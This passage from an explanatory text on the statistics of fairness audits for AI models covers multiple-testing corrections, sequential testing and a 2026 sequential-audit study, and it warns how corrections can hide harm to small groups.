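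With $N$ tests, the auditor has to read the normal curve at about $x = \sqrt{2\ln N}$. The exponent stays small only if $(\ln N)^{3/2}$ is small compared with $\sqrt n$, or equivalently if $\ln N$ is small compared with $n^{1/3}$. Fan and colleagues prove that this condition is enough for the normal curve or Student's t-distribution to give the right overall error rate, and that it is also necessary unless the skewness is zero on average. If the scores have a fixed range and the auditor replaces the curve with a bootstrap of each test's own scores, the limit on $\ln N$ rises from $n^{1/3}$ to $n^{1/2}$, because the bootstrap captures the skewness in the data.

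These are statements about growth rates, so they don't establish that 1,000 scores are enough for 50 tests. They do show that the number of tests can rise very quickly with the number of scores. With 100 scores and 20 tests, $n^{1/3}$ is 4.6 and $\ln N$ is 3.0. With 10,000 scores and 2,000 tests, $n^{1/3}$ is 21.5 and $\ln N$ is 7.6. An audit with 10,000 independent scores per test is therefore in a much better position to run 2,000 tests than an audit with 100 is to run 20.

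The theorem comes from genetics, where researchers test thousands of genes on a handful of samples, and the examples are extreme. With six samples, a t-statistic of 6.7 has a p-value of 0.0011 under Student's t-distribution and 0.00000000002 under the normal curve. In simulations with 6 to 50 samples and hundreds or thousands of tests, Fan and colleagues found the normal approximation too inaccurate to be useful. The bootstrap was more accurate than the t-distribution at 20 and 50 samples, and the t-distribution was most accurate at 6. A fairness audit that averages the scores for each name can easily have only six numbers per group.

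The smallest possible p-value of a permutation test also matters more at strict significance levels. With five names per group it is 0.008, so no result can pass the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0025 for twenty tests. With six names per group it is 0.0022, which is just below the threshold.

### Looking at the data before the audit is finished

If an auditor collects replies in batches, runs the Z-test after each batch and stops as soon as the p-value drops below 0.05, the false alarm rate rises above 5%. With equal-sized batches, it is 14% after five tests, 19% after ten and 25% after twenty. These rates are lower than they would be for independent tests because each test reuses the earlier replies. If the auditor sets no limit on the number of tests, the rate is 100%, because Z keeps fluctuating and will eventually cross any fixed value.

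If the number of looks is fixed in advance, the auditor can use a stricter critical value at each look. For five looks, a critical value of 2.41 keeps the total false-positive rate at 5%.

With a sequential test, an auditor can check the results after every reply. Abraham Wald's version, from the 1940s, compares two specific hypotheses, such as a gap of zero and a gap of five points. After each reply, the auditor divides the probability of all the data so far under the second hypothesis by their probability under the first. If the gap is zero, the probability that this ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter how often the auditor checks.

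*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) adapts this to an audit with a tolerance of five percentage points. Because many possible gaps fall within the tolerance, the audit recalculates the best-fitting gap on each side of it after every query and compares how probable the data are under each. The model fails when the data are 16 times more probable under the best-fitting gap outside the tolerance, and passes when they are about 5 times more probable under the one within it. If neither happens within 4,000 queries, the result is inconclusive. Wald's guarantee no longer holds when the gaps are refitted after each query, and the paper claims no exact error rates.

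They tested neural networks that predict high incomes, in two sets of census data called ACS and Adult, with 20 runs of each audit. These are four of the results:

| Gap between men and women in | True gap (points) | Average queries | Right | Inconclusive | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share predicted to have a high income (Adult) | 17.2 | 191 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Share predicted to have a high income (ACS) | 9.2 | 2,349 | 75% | 25% | 0% |
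| Share of true high earners identified (Adult) | 7.5 | 2,751 | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| Share of true high earners identified (ACS) | 0.9 | 1,257 | 90% | 0% | 10% |

The sequential audit saves a lot when the true gap is far from the tolerance and very little when it is close. In the last row, two of the 20 runs gave wrong verdicts. That is compatible with a true error rate from about 1% to 32%, so 20 runs are too few to tell whether the procedure keeps its error rate at or below 5%.

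Pitsiorlas and colleagues compare these figures with an audit that always uses its full budget and was right in 95% to 100% of runs. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the sequential audit. For high earners in the Adult data, the full budget was the entire pool of 3,362 records, which they also used to determine the correct answer, so the full audit could hardly have been wrong.

Repeating an audit on a deployed model is another way of running many tests. A fair model tested afresh every month at the 0.05 level has a 46% chance of failing at least one test within a year.

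### Corrections can hide harm to small groups

Correcting for multiple tests makes every real gap harder to detect. A test with 80% power at the 0.05 level has 41% power after a Bonferroni correction for twenty tests, and 25% after a correction for a hundred. Restoring 80% power with twenty tests takes 90% more scores. An auditor can usually collect more replies for a large group, but may already have all the data available for a small one. Five toxic replies out of 200 for one group and none for the other gave a mid-p value of 0.030, which is significant at the 0.05 level but not at the Bonferroni level of 0.025 for two tests.

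It also matters who chooses the measures. A company that knows its chatbot has a problem with one dialect could ask auditors to test a hundred harmless measures as well, and the correction for multiple tests could then make the dialect result statistically insignificant.

These are good reasons to choose the correction carefully, but weak reasons to skip it. An auditor who reports every p-value below 0.05 from hundreds of tests will make real harm hard to distinguish from false alarms, and the company can then easily dismiss all the findings.

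With a chatbot, the best solution is often to test twice. The auditor first tests all the measures at 0.05, then retests the significant ones on new prompts and corrects only for those. If three of twenty measures are significant in the first test, the level for each on the new data is 0.05/3 = 0.017 instead of 0.05/20 = 0.0025. Medical researchers can rarely collect new data this way, but an auditor can easily generate new chatbot replies. For records that an auditor can't regenerate, Cherian and Candès suggest a related approach of looking for suspicious groups in one part of the data and testing them in the rest. Splitting the data reduces power because each part is smaller than the whole.

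An auditor can also divide the 5% unequally, because Bonferroni's argument works for any levels that add up to 0.05. Three measures of serious harm could each get 0.01, which leaves 0.02 for the other seventeen, or about 0.0012 each. The auditor has to choose the division before seeing the scores.

The problem largely disappears when the company has to prove that its model is fair, because correcting an equivalence test makes it harder for the model to pass. If a regulator issues separate certificates for twenty groups and wants at most a 5% chance that any of them is wrong, each group's estimated gap has to lie at least 2.81 standard errors inside the tolerance, instead of 1.645. The company would have to collect more data for small groups to meet this requirement.
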